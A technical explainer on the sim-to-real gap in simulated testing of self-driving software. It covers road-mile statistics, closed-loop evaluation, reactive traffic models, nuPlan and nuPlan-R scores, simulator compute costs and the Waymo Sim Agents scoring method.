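# The sim-to-real gap in simulated tests of self-driving software, and what simulator fidelity costs

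## What a driving simulator replaces, and what the sim-to-real gap is

Self-driving software turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a planned path, or directly into steering and speed commands. Developers and researchers test most of it in simulators, programs that let the software drive a virtual car and compute what happens next. The software under test is called the *driving policy*, and the car it controls is the *ego vehicle*. An *end-to-end policy* is a single learned network that turns camera or lidar input into planned motion. A *planner* solves an easier problem because it is given the positions of roads and road users and only has to compute how to move.

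A simulator lets developers test self-driving software without endangering anyone and rerun the same scene after every change. But the results are for the simulated world, and the difference between what happens there and in the corresponding real drive is the *sim-to-real gap*. Simulators vary widely in the methods meant to narrow this gap and in the amount of computing those methods need.

### Why road miles run out

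Deaths on the road are rare per mile, and this makes them very hard to measure by driving. In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how hard. In 2013 US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Let *R* be the probability that a self-driving car covers one mile without a death. The probability of *n* such miles in a row is $R^n$, so a clean run of *n* miles supports the claim "at least this safe" with confidence $C = 1 - R^n$. Solving for the distance gives

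$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}$$

Human drivers have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. That distance is about three divided by the human death rate per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it.

That requirement is lenient because it assumes no deaths during the test. One death raises it to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, takes 11 billion, and for cars only 5% better Kalra and Paddock calculate 215 billion. Less severe events need far fewer miles because they are more common. Reported injuries are about seventy times as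 common as deaths, and the equivalent of the no-deaths test takes 3.9 million miles without a reported injury.

The RAND report's arithmetic still holds, because the US death rate has changed little. It was 1.10 per 100 million miles in 2025, according to the *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously when the RAND report came out, and its successor, Waymo, counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. It still does not report deaths separately, because the miles are too few for a statistically significant result.

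A second problem, which more driving does not solve, is that Waymo's figures can't show that next month's software version is safe before its release. Waymo pools its miles across releases, since splitting them would weaken the statistics, so the figures describe a series of past versions. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) adds that road tests expose other people to the failures the tests are meant to find.

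Waymo's researchers have used simulation to study deaths, reconstructing fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and putting the company's software in the simulated cars. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. How reliable these figures are depends on how the simulator represented the real street.

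### Once round the loop

A driving simulator repeats one cycle. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system that contains every stage of it. Each step starts with the state of the scene: the road, the ego vehicle, and the position and pose of every other road user. From this state the simulator computes what the ego vehicle's sensors would pick up, in AETHER's case camera images and a lidar sweep. This stage is called *sensor simulation*. The policy receives the synthetic data in place of real data and returns a planned path. A vehicle model then moves the ego vehicle along that path for one step. AETHER's vehicle model is kinematic, so it computes motion from geometry and leaves out the forces on the tyres. Finally, the other road users move, and the new state starts the next step.

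*RECAST* (2026), another simulator that rebuilds recorded drives, uses steps of a tenth of a second, so a single *rollout* (one run of a scene from start to end) takes 160 steps to cover 16 seconds of driving. A simulator for planners skips the sensor stage and passes the positions straight to the policy.

The loop can be cut in two places, and most of the field's terms describe where. Suppose a recording shows a human driver waiting behind a parked van while a car in the next lane comes up from behind and passes at 40 km/h. The policy under test edges out into that lane instead of waiting.

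*Open-loop evaluation* measures the distance between the policy's planned path and the path the human drove, which might be a metre and a half. The plan never moves the ego vehicle, so it can't cause a collision or a near miss. *Closed-loop evaluation* moves the ego vehicle according to the plan, and from the next step on, the camera views come from its new position. Small errors can therefore build on each other, as they do on the road.

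Under *log replay*, the car behind repeats its recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does, so here it drives into the ego vehicle at 40 km/h. *Reactive agents* are simulated road users whose movements depend on the ego vehicle, and a reactive car would brake. A real driver would probably brake too, though occasionally one would be distracted by a phone.

Log replay therefore produces crashes that a real driver would have avoided. Li and colleagues measured this effect by testing four driving policies in both log replay and reactive traffic. Their reactive cars follow the recorded path and speed until something blocks the way, brake according to a standard car-following formula (the intelligent driver model, or IDM), and then return to the recorded timeline. Compared with this traffic, log replay inflated the collision rate but under-counted the collisions that the ego vehicle caused.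 One likely reason for the under-count is that recorded cars keep to their schedule, so an ego vehicle that falls behind has no cars near it to hit.

The result depends partly on how Li and colleagues assign blame. They count the ego vehicle as at fault unless it is standing still or a faster vehicle hits it from behind. This rule rightly excuses the ego vehicle when a replayed car runs into it, but it would also excuse it for a reckless cut-in that left the car behind no time to stop.

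Reactive traffic has its own weakness, because its cars behave too well. A car that follows a braking formula is never distracted, so a driving policy that barges into gaps will get away with it. It is also hard to check whether simulated traffic reacts as people would, since recordings show only how people responded to the drive that took place. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) addresses this by giving traffic models ego movements that differ from the recording. Li and colleagues had the same shortage of data for pedestrians. Their model gives a person at the kerb a probability of stepping out that depends on, among other things, the gap to the nearest approaching vehicle, the time spent waiting and whether there is a marked crossing. They fitted most of its coefficients to recorded crossings, but had to assume the one for a yielding car because the recordings rarely showed a car yielding.

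A simulator can also replay the ego vehicle's recorded path. *Cam2Sim* (2026) has a mode that does this frame by frame, so that its developers can compare rendered images with the originals from the same viewpoint. This comparison tests the images but not the policy's driving, because the policy doesn't control the car in this mode.

### Four ways to build the world

The simplest simulators move objects across a map using recorded positions and produce no sensor data. The planner benchmark nuPlan works like this, and *Dash2Sim* (2026) extends it to road works by recovering the positions from dashcam videos. Game-engine simulators, of which CARLA is the best known, draw a hand-made 3D town and let the tester control everything in it. *Neural reconstruction* learns a 3D scene from a recorded drive and can render it from places the recording car never went. A *world model* is a generative model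 that produces the next camera frame or scene state from past ones and the car's actions.

Li and colleagues summarize the typical weaknesses of each approach. Game-engine images look synthetic, and their objects are costly to make. Generative models produce realistic images, but they need a lot of computing and can add false details or be inconsistent from one frame to the next. Reconstructed scenes look right along the recorded path but get worse as the ego vehicle leaves it, which tends to happen in closed-loop evaluation.

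### Six places where simulation and road can part

Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies of the sim-to-real gap. They divide a test into six parts, each of which can be real or simulated. The last column gives illustrative examples.

| Part | What it covers | A typical mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Road layout and surroundings, weather, light | Crisp lane markings where the real ones have worn away |
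| Actors | Other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and how they behave | The car behind always brakes |
| Perception | The sensors and the data they deliver | No glare, no dirt on the lens |
| Localization | The car's estimate of its own position and state | The simulator hands over the exact position |
| Actuation | Steering, brakes, throttle, vehicle dynamics | The virtual brakes bite at once |
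| Control computer | The hardware and software that run the policy | Simulated time stops while the policy computes |

The last row is easy to overlook. If a policy needs 0.2 seconds to produce a plan, the delay has no effect in a simulator that pauses until the plan is ready. On the road at 50 km/h, the car travels 2.8 metres in that time.

Because each part of a test can be either real or simulated, a single test can mix the two. A physical control computer can process simulated images, and a real car on a test track can brake for virtual pedestrians. Calling a whole test "simulated" is therefore not very informative. A planner benchmark with replayed traffic, for example, may have real road layouts, real human movements that do not respond to the ego vehicle, and no perception stage.

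A mismatch in one of the parts may or may not matter to the outcome. For this reason Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate the *reality gap*, the difference between the two environments, from the *performance gap*, the difference between one policy's results in them:

$$G_{\text{perf}} = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and *J* its expected score. If a policy ignores the colour of the sky, drawing the sky in the wrong colour causes no performance gap. The gap depends on both the simulator and the policy, so a simulator that works well for one policy can work badly for the next.

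The formula takes the absolute value, so it hides the direction of the error, which matters more than its size. Lambertenghi and colleagues call the two directions *false confidence* and *false alarms*. A simulator that is easier than the road creates false confidence, because failures that would occur in reality never appear. One that is harder than the road, or broken in some spot, raises false alarms, and engineers spend their time on defects of the simulator. In the example of the parked van, log replay raises a false alarm over a merge that a real driver would have allowed, while a simulated car that brakes every time gives false confidence in a policy that will eventually meet an inattentive driver. The two kinds of error can also cancel out. If a policy fails in ten of a hundred simulated scenes and in ten of the hundred real ones, the performance gap is zero, even if the failures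 occur in different scenes.

Training and testing in the same simulator can also create false confidence. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a policy can score well by exploiting modelling errors, which will also raise its score in a test that contains the same errors.

Some simulators flag collisions that may be false alarms. Li and colleagues measure how well a policy's object detector works on rendered images as the ego vehicle drifts sideways from the recorded path, relative to how well it works on the path. From this they derive a distance within which they trust the images. They flag every step where the vehicle is beyond that distance or its heading is more than 10 degrees off, and they report whether the flag was on for each collision. The flag covers only the extra loss in detector performance from leaving the path. Measuring the loss already present on the path requires a separate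 comparison with real images.

That comparison also shows why three terms that are often used interchangeably should be kept distinct. *Fidelity* is how accurately a simulator reproduces a chosen property of the real world. *Realism* is looser, a general resemblance to real images, scenes or behaviour. *Domain shift* is a difference between two sets of data, usually the data a policy learned from and the data it encounters later. It can occur without a simulator, as when a policy trained in dry California first drives in snow. It also occurs when a policy trained on real photographs is tested in a game engine, where the policy may fail for reasons unrelated to its driving.

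Li and colleagues scored several renderers for realism and fidelity on 17 reconstructed scenes. They measured realism with FID, which compares the statistics of rendered and real images (lower is closer). For fidelity, they ran the object detector inside UniAD, an end-to-end policy, and recorded its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding the right objects in the right places. The detector scored 0.380 on real images. Images from OmniRe, a reconstruction method, were less realistic by this measure than those from NeuroNCAP, a simulator (FID 47.2 against 40.4), but the detector scored 0.263 on OmniRe's images and only 0.125 on NeuroNCAP's. AETHER's images were far more realistic than either, with an FID of 16.9, but the detector scored 0.265 on them, almost the same as on OmniRe's.

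### What a simulated test costs

The computing bill for a closed-loop evaluation is a product:

*scenes × seconds per scene × steps per second × (rendering + traffic + policy)*

where the bracket holds the computing time for one step. A test of 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds, at 10 steps a second, has 200,000 steps and needs 200,000 runs of the policy. If the car has six cameras, the simulator must also render 1.2 million images. NAVSIM, which *WorldOcc* (2026) classes as a short-horizon, non-reactive "pseudo-simulation", scores a single plan per scene. For the same 1,000 scenes this takes 1,000 policy runs, and the images come from the recording.

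As an illustration, if each of the six images in a step takes 20 milliseconds to render, the policy takes 100 milliseconds to run and the traffic takes 5, one step takes 225 milliseconds of GPU time and the whole test takes 12.5 GPU-hours. Each simulated second takes 2.25 GPU-seconds, a figure that can be compared across simulators of very different design. Testing only a planner, without camera images, removes more than half of the GPU time, and the saving is larger still because a planner is usually a much smaller network.

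Reducing the other factors also saves money, but each reduction lowers fidelity. Halving the number of steps per second halves the cost, but at 10 steps a second, an ego vehicle travelling at 50 km/h already moves 1.4 metres between steps. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the same trade-off in robot simulators, where smaller time steps make motion more accurate but take longer to compute. The formula omits two costs. Neural reconstruction has to learn each scene before anyone can drive in it. Some simulators also give different outcomes when the same test runs twice, so careful testers repeat each scene, which multiplies the cost by the number of repeats.

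At the illustrative compute rate, simulation cannot make up for the shortage of road miles. The 1,000 scenes add up to 5.6 hours of driving, or about 140 miles at 25 miles per hour. Driving 275 million miles at that speed would take 11 million simulated hours and roughly 25 million GPU-hours for every release. Testers therefore leave out the uneventful miles and concentrate on difficult scenes, which affects what they can conclude from the results.

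### Three uses of a result

Finding faults is the least demanding use of a simulator, because the simulator only has to provoke some real failures. An engineer who sees the simulated car clip a cyclist can look at the rollout, decide whether the policy or the rendering caused it, and discard the failure if it is an artefact. False alarms waste time. Faults also stay hidden when the car does better in simulation than it would on the road, which is bad, but an engineer who is only looking for faults doesn't claim to have found them all.

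Ranking two policies also requires the simulator's errors to affect both about equally. A simulator that scores every policy 10 points too low still ranks them correctly. One that is nearly perfect for policy A but scores policy B 10 points too low may rank them wrongly, even though its average gap is smaller.

Measurements by Li and colleagues suggest that this is a real problem. Besides UniAD, they tested VAD, another end-to-end policy, whose detector scored 0.202 on real images. On AETHER's images, rendered along the recorded path, UniAD kept 70% of its detection score and VAD kept 84%. On images from HUGSIM, another reconstruction-based simulator, UniAD kept 63% and VAD only 55%. AETHER therefore lowered UniAD's score proportionally more, while HUGSIM lowered VAD's more. Detection is only part of driving, and the sample is small, but if the two policies drove about equally well, the two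 simulators could plausibly rank them differently.

Predicting a real-world rate, such as injuries per million miles, is the hardest use of a simulator. The simulator must get the frequency of failures right as well as their order. The scenes must also represent the road, or the tester must know how often each kind of scene occurs there and weight it accordingly, because a collision rate measured on hard scenes applies only to hard scenes. For the rarest events, even very small simulator errors matter. A simulator that produced one spurious fatal crash every ten million miles would make a perfect policy appear to kill people at nine times the human rate.

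## nuPlan: what changes when the other traffic reacts

Closed-loop simulation takes the least compute when it leaves out the sensors, as in nuPlan, a widely used planner benchmark from the self-driving company Motional.

Every nuPlan scene starts from a recording. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, none of it in heavy rain or at night. The team's software labelled the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists afterwards, using frames from before and after each moment, whereas a car has no access to later frames while driving. Planners receive these labels as if they were correct, a setting researchers call perfect perception.

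The labels do contain errors. For instance, the team inferred traffic-light states from how the cars moved, and the inference was right 68.7% of the time on hand-labelled frames. To measure how much clean labels raise a planner's score, they also added noise to the position and size of each road user, about as large as the errors of an in-car detector. The closed-loop score of UrbanDriver, a learned planner, fell from 0.67 to 0.64. This is a mild test because the noise never removes a pedestrian from the planner's input, as a missed detection would.

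Each scene lasts 15 seconds and is simulated in steps of a tenth of a second. At each step the planner gets its route, its goal and the last 2 seconds of everyone's movements, and returns a path for the next 8 seconds. A controller then steers a simple vehicle model along the path, so a planner gains nothing by proposing motions no car could make.

### What the three scores reward

The open-loop score measures how closely the planner's paths match the human driver's at 3, 5 and 8 seconds ahead. The part of the score based on average position error falls to zero when that error reaches 8 metres. The whole scene scores zero if more than 30% of the paths miss badly, for example by over 16 metres at 8 seconds.

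The two closed-loop scores reward safe and lawful progress. nuPlan computes one with log replay and one with reactive agents, using the same formula:

$$\text{scene score} = \prod_{m} \text{score}_m \times \frac{\sum_{w} \text{weight}_w \cdot \text{score}_w}{\sum_{w} \text{weight}_w}$$

The product covers serious failures. *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) gives the thresholds. A scene scores zero if the planner causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, leaves the drivable area, drives more than 6 metres against oncoming traffic, or covers less than 20% of the human driver's distance. Hitting one traffic cone halves the score.

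The weighted average covers everything else. Progress relative to the human and time to collision each have weight 5, keeping to the speed limit has weight 4, and comfort has weight 2. A planner passes the time-to-collision test only if the ego vehicle never comes within 0.95 seconds of a crash, assuming that everyone holds their speed and heading. A planner that covers 80% of the human's distance and does everything else right scores (5 + 4 + 4 + 2)/16, or 0.94. If it also dips below 0.95 seconds once, it scores 0.63. Slow progress therefore lowers the score much less than a near miss does, and Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics reward conservative driving.

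### A car that reacts only to what is ahead

In the reactive mode, every other vehicle starts at its recorded position and speed and then follows the centre line of its lane. The intelligent driver model (IDM), the car-following formula that AETHER's traffic also uses, sets its acceleration:

$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^{2}, \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

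Here *v* is the car's speed, $v_0$ the speed it would choose on an empty road, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and $\Delta v$ how fast that gap is closing. The desired gap $s^*$ is the sum of a minimum distance $s_0$, the distance the car covers in *T* seconds, and an allowance for closing speed. The car brakes when the actual gap is much shorter than the desired one. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) uses settings close to nuPlan's: $v_0$ = 15 m/s, $s_0$ = 1 m, *T* = 1.5 s, *a* = 1 m/s², *b* = 3 m/s² and $\delta$ = 4.

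A car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), 20 metres behind one at 5 m/s, has a desired gap of 1 + 15 + 50/(2√3), or 30.4 metres. Its acceleration is 1 − 0.20 − (30.4/20)², or −1.5 m/s². A human driver would brake in much the same unhurried way.

Now suppose the slower car starts in the next lane and pulls over 10 metres ahead of the follower, as the ego vehicle might to get round a parked van. Until the car enters the follower's path, the formula treats the road ahead as clear, and the follower speeds up at 0.8 m/s². Once it does, the squared term becomes (30.4/10)² and the formula gives −8.5 m/s², close to an emergency stop. A human driver would have eased off when the other car began to drift across.

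nuPlan softens this a little. When it looks for the vehicle ahead, it stretches the outline of each road user in proportion to its speed, so a merging car counts somewhat earlier. It isn't enough, according to Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, who find that IDM cars carry on regardless of attempted lane changes and brake too hard when the other car merges anyway. They never change lanes themselves either. And pedestrians and cyclists don't react at all, even in the reactive mode. nuPlan replays them, because its designers judged their behaviour too uncooperative to model.

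### 2023: open loop and closed loop disagree

In 2023, Dauner and colleagues published a comparison that still shapes how researchers use nuPlan. They built two very simple planners. *PDM-Open* is a small neural network whose only inputs are the centre line of the lane ahead and the ego vehicle's own recent motion, so it has no information about other road users. *PDM-Closed* uses the IDM formula, with no learning, to generate 15 candidate paths from five target speeds and three sideways offsets. It simulates each path for 4 seconds and picks the one with the best score.

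They tested these and other planners on 1,118 scenes of 14 types, a set now known as Val14. Scores run from 0 to 100. GC-PGP is an earlier learned planner.

| Driver | Open-loop | Closed-loop, log replay | Closed-loop, IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human's recording | 100 | 94 | 80 |

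The network with no data on other traffic was best at resembling a human and among the worst at driving, partly because it can't avoid cars it has no data on, and partly because small errors compound. Suppose a planner's paths always point a tenth of a degree too far to the right. In open loop each path starts from the human's position, so at 10 m/s its far end, 80 metres ahead, is 14 centimetres off, which hardly affects its score. In closed loop the car turns by that tenth of a degree at every step, and the next path starts from the new heading. After five seconds the car is 2.2 metres to the right and partly out of its lane, and the error grows with the square of the time. A learned planner could in principle steer back, but its training data contain few examples of a car in that position, because people don't usually drive there.

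PDM-Closed has the opposite problem. If it drives 1 m/s slower than the human did, its 8-second path ends 8 metres short, which is safe but lowers its open-loop score.

PDM-Hybrid scores well in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. It uses a small network to correct the far end of a rule-based path. In simulation, the planner replaces this path every tenth of a second, so the ego vehicle never reaches the corrected part. The correction raises the open-loop score without changing how the vehicle drives. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won nuPlan's 2023 planning challenge.

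Most of this evidence casts doubt on open-loop scores, but PDM-Closed's score of 92 is also somewhat suspect. The planner picks its path with a function that closely copies nuPlan's closed-loop metrics, including their weights, so it optimises nearly the same quantity the benchmark measures.

### How a recorded human loses 14 points

The oddest result is in the table's last row, where the human's own recording scores 94 when the other cars also repeat their recordings. It falls short of 100 partly because people speed. Against IDM traffic, the same recording scores 80, well below the score of a planner that follows centre lines.

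For example, a car pulls away from a red light at 2 m/s². The human driver, 4 metres behind, sets off one second later at the same rate. After five seconds the car in front has moved 25 metres and the human 16, so the gap has grown to 13 metres. If an IDM car with the settings above replaces the car in front, it can't accelerate faster than 1 m/s², so it moves at most 12.5 metres in that time. The replayed human is then at most half a metre from its bumper and hits it a moment later. nuPlan counts this as the human's fault, since the human's car is the ego vehicle and ran into a car in front.

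A live driver would have braked, so 80 isn't the score a good human driver would get. It reflects how far IDM traffic strays from the real traffic, and that a recording can't adapt to the difference.

Some of the penalty would also fall on a planner that can adapt, because crude reactions favour timid lane-following. If a planner merges as people do, into a gap that a real driver would open, the IDM car may hold its speed until the two are almost touching. If they collide during the lane change, the planner is at fault and the scene scores zero. A planner that waits behind the van loses only some progress, as long as it covers at least a fifth of the human's distance.

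In nuPlan's baseline tests, IDM also served as a planner and had the highest closed-loop scores, 0.73 with log replay and 0.76 with reactive traffic, against 0.68 and 0.67 for UrbanDriver. Karnchanachari and colleagues, who designed nuPlan, warned that traffic built on the same assumptions about driving may give the IDM planner an unfair advantage.

Later measurements suggest that a planner's familiarity with the simulated traffic can matter a great deal. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a planner by letting it drive among copies of itself, then tested it on 1,000 difficult scenes from Waymo's recordings. It caused a collision in 0.5% of scenes when copies of itself drove the other cars, in 4% with IDM traffic and in 21% with log replay. Some of the replay collisions are false alarms, because replayed cars don't brake for the planner, but that can't explain the rise from 0.5% to 4%, since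 the other cars react in both of those tests.

### nuPlan-R: learned traffic around the ego vehicle

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rule with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into plausible trajectories over several steps. The model assigns a separate noise level to each vehicle at each moment, with little noise for the known past and a lot for the future. Whenever the scene changes, the true positions replace the predicted ones and the network fills in the rest to fit them, so the ego vehicle's actual movements affect what the other cars do next.

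Only some of the cars react. At each update, nuPlan-R ranks the surrounding vehicles by an interaction score:

$$\mathcal{I}_i = w_d\, e^{-d_i/d_{\text{thresh}}} + w_v\,\frac{|v_{i,\text{rel}}|}{\max |v_{\text{rel}}|} + w_h\,\bigl(1 - |\cos\Delta\theta_i|\bigr)$$

The three terms are higher for vehicles that are close to the ego vehicle, differ greatly from it in speed, or have a heading that crosses its own. The diffusion model drives the top *k* vehicles, and the rest follow their recordings. The heading term is zero for a car going the same way as the ego vehicle. A car keeping pace in the next lane, the one a lane change would affect, can therefore rank in the top *k* only by being close.

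To check how realistic this traffic is, Peng and colleagues ran 8-second simulations in which Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, drove the ego vehicle. The divergence compares the distribution of times to collision in the simulations with the distribution in the recordings, and zero would mean that the two are identical.

| Measure | Recorded traffic | IDM | nuPlan-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision divergence (×10⁻²) | – | 6.15 | 1.49 |
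| Variety of trajectories (entropy) | 0.988 | 0.841 | 0.987 |
| Vehicles leaving the road | 4.36% | 0% | 4.79% |
| Collisions among the other vehicles | 0.40% | 0.17% | 0.44% |
| Collisions with the ego vehicle | 1.53% | 2.33% | 1.45% |

IDM traffic is more orderly than real traffic but collides with the ego vehicle more often. The 4.36% of recorded cars that "leave the road" probably reflect labelling and map errors or cars turning into driveways, and the learned traffic reproduces these. Replaying the less relevant cars brings nuPlan-R closer to the recordings almost by definition. That can't be the main cause of the improvement, though, because Nexus, the earlier diffusion model that Peng and colleagues built on, already reaches a divergence of 1.80 without their selection step.

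They then ran eight planners against both kinds of traffic on two sets of scenes. Test14-random is a general sample. For each scene type, Test14-hard contains the 20 scenes out of 100 on which PDM-Closed did worst. *Success* is the share of hard scenes with a score above zero, and *pass* is the share of hard scenes in which every core measure exceeds 0.5. Both are measured with nuPlan-R traffic.

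| Driver | Random, IDM | Random, nuPlan-R | Hard, IDM | Hard, nuPlan-R | Hard, success | Hard, pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human's recording | 75.86 | 94.25 | 68.80 | 85.85 | 91.54% | 78.67% |
| IDM (rules) | 72.42 | 70.75 | 62.26 | 57.49 | 67.66% | 43.49% |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.64 | 90.62 | 75.19 | 67.33 | 80.88% | 46.69% |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 91.29 | 90.48 | 76.07 | 67.44 | 80.15% | 47.06% |
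| GC-PGP (learned) | 56.46 | 59.79 | 42.80 | 46.13 | 55.51% | 29.78% |
| UrbanDriver (learned) | 60.92 | 66.19 | 49.06 | 55.71 | 65.07% | 40.81% |
| RasterModel (learned) | 68.64 | 66.28 | 52.44 | 51.12 | 58.09% | 36.40% |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.86 | 84.98 | 60.34 | 73.41 | 79.41% | 67.28% |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 83.21 | 88.46 | 68.83 | 75.70 | 84.19% | 64.70% |

On the random scenes, the order of the eight planners doesn't change. PDM-Closed stays first, although its lead over Diffusion Planner shrinks from 8.4 points to 2.2. On the hard scenes, Diffusion Planner rises from third to first and PlanTF from fifth to second, while both PDM planners drop behind them. PlanTF also has the highest pass rate, 67% against PDM-Closed's 47%. The human's recording regains 17 to 18 points. Peng and colleagues conclude that nuPlan-R brings out the strengths of learned planners, and all five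 except RasterModel do gain.

nuPlan-R's traffic moves more like recorded traffic, which is an improvement, but the planner scores give some reason to doubt that it responds to an unusual manoeuvre as people would. On the hard scenes, *MISTY* (2026) lists log-replay scores of 65.08 for PDM-Closed and 56.15 for IDM, and *ExecDiffuser* (2026) lists 75.99 for Diffusion Planner. On nuPlan-R, the three planners score 67.33, 57.49 and 75.70, respectively. On the random scenes, all three score within a point of their log-replay results. So log replay already produces the reshuffle at the top of the hard set. Either the learned cars behave so realistically that they mostly do what the recorded ones did, or so few of them react that nuPlan-R is close to log replay. Telling these explanations apart would take a test like ReactSim-Bench, in which the ego vehicle departs from its recording on purpose.

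A second experiment with learned traffic had partly different results. Hagedorn and colleagues added SMART to nuPlan. SMART is a network that predicts each vehicle's next half second much as a language model predicts the next word, and it won Waymo's 2024 contest for human-like simulated traffic. Nearly all of the 14 planners they tested scored lower than with IDM traffic, although many improved in lane changes and turns. In both studies, rule-based planners did worse in hard scenes with learned traffic. Planners trained to imitate people did worse in easy scenes with SMART but mostly did better with nuPlan-R. One possible cause is that SMART replaces IDM entirely, whereas nuPlan-R leaves most of the background traffic to replay.

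Neither Peng's team nor anyone else in this comparison drove the same scenes on a road, so nobody can say which ranking is right. For conclusions about real driving, I would trust a nuPlan ranking only where it stays the same when the traffic model changes. GC-PGP scores below 60 in every version and very likely drives poorly. It is unclear whether PDM-Closed or Diffusion Planner drives better. None of these scores can be converted into a collision rate, and none covers failures that begin with a camera or lidar.

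### Running cost, and the leaders in 2026

Distelzweig and colleagues timed nuPlan on 100 scenes with IDM controlling both the ego vehicle and the traffic. A 15-second scene took 27 seconds on one processor core, or 1.8 core-seconds per simulated second. At that rate, Val14 takes about 8.5 core-hours and no GPU. The planner's own computing adds to this. PDM-Hybrid takes 96 milliseconds per plan, or 14 seconds per scene. Distelzweig and colleagues' own simulator ran the same 100 scenes in 1.8 seconds each, so most of nuPlan's time is software overhead.

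Learned traffic takes more computation, but few figures have been published. Hagedorn and colleagues run SMART once per half second of driving, or 30 times per scene, and training it took four days on a single high-end GPU. The diffusion model in nuPlan-R updates ten times a second. Peng and colleagues let only some cars react, partly to reduce computation, but don't report the time per scene.

On Val14, three years of work on learned planners have not clearly beaten PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner from 2023. *ExecDiffuser* (October 2026) lists PDM-Closed at 92.84 with log replay and 92.12 with IDM traffic. Intent2Drive, the planner in *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026), gets 93.02 with replay and 84.05 with IDM traffic. *CaRL* (2025) describes a planner trained by trial and error inside the simulator, which gets 90.6 with IDM traffic. *Mosaic* (2026) names GIGAFLOW, which also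 learned by trial and error, as the leading learned planner. *ExecDiffuser*'s own planner now leads PDM-Closed by 85.62 to 84.49 when scores are averaged over Val14 and the two Test14 sets, each with both kinds of traffic. It is still about 5 points behind on Val14 with IDM traffic.

Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to the scenes, most of which a planner can solve by following its lane and checking for collisions. Researchers have also begun to vary the traffic. *Driving is a Game* (2025), for example, uses replay, IDM and SMART. On a random sample of Waymo scenes, Distelzweig and colleagues found that PDM-Closed beat their self-taught planner 64 to 58 when IDM drove the other cars, but lost 52 to 48 when the other cars drove cautiously.

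## The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge: measuring how human simulated traffic is

The nuPlan ranking of planners can change with the simulated traffic, so testers need to know which traffic behaves most like real drivers. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public contest for traffic models, has tried to measure this since 2023.

Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) set up the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge to encourage simulated traffic that responds to the self-driving car, unlike log replay, but yields to it less readily than the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM).

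### The task

A model receives a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded movement for every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian in a scene. It then simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, in steps of a tenth of a second, for up to 128 road users. The test set has about 44,500 scenes. As in nuPlan, the model works with positions, not simulated sensor data. To keep the task manageable, the challenge adds no road users after the first step, so the simulations leave out events such as a car appearing from behind a parked lorry.

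The rules require a closed loop, in which the model receives the updated scene as the simulation runs instead of generating all eight seconds at once. Entrants must simulate the ego vehicle with a separate component that is given only what has happened so far. In principle, testers could later replace that component with a new release of driving software. Entrants upload trajectories, not programs, so in 2023 the organisers had to judge from written reports whether a model followed the rules. Some entries did not fully comply.

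### Scoring a simulated car

People might do many different things in the same situation, but a recording shows only one of them, as Waymo's *Sim Agents* page notes. The score therefore measures how probable the recorded future would be if the model's 32 simulated futures covered everything that could have happened.

For one road user and one feature, such as speed, the calculation starts with the simulated speed at each of the 80 steps in all 32 rollouts, 2,560 values in total. The scoring program sorts them into 20 bins and computes the share in each, adding a tiny amount to every bin so that none is empty. It then looks up the bin of the recorded speed at each step and takes the geometric mean of the 80 shares:

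$$m = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{80} \hat{P}(k_t)\Bigr)^{1/80}$$

Here $k_t$ is the bin of the recorded value at step *t*, and $\hat{P}(k)$ is the share of simulated values in bin *k*.

Suppose a recorded car drives at 9 m/s for six seconds and then at 5 m/s for two. A model puts half of its 2,560 values in the 9 m/s bin, a quarter in the 5 m/s bin and the rest elsewhere. Its speed score is $0.5^{0.75} \times 0.25^{0.25}$, or 0.42. A model whose car never slows down puts almost none of its values in the 5 m/s bin and scores about 0.08. Copying the recording 32 times gives $0.75^{0.75} \times 0.25^{0.25}$, or 0.57, the highest possible score for this car.

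The histogram ignores the order of events, so a simulated car that drives slowly for the first two seconds and then speeds up would also score 0.57. Montali and colleagues chose this so that a model need not reproduce each event at the exact moment it happened. The drawback is that giving way depends largely on timing, which the histogram doesn't capture.
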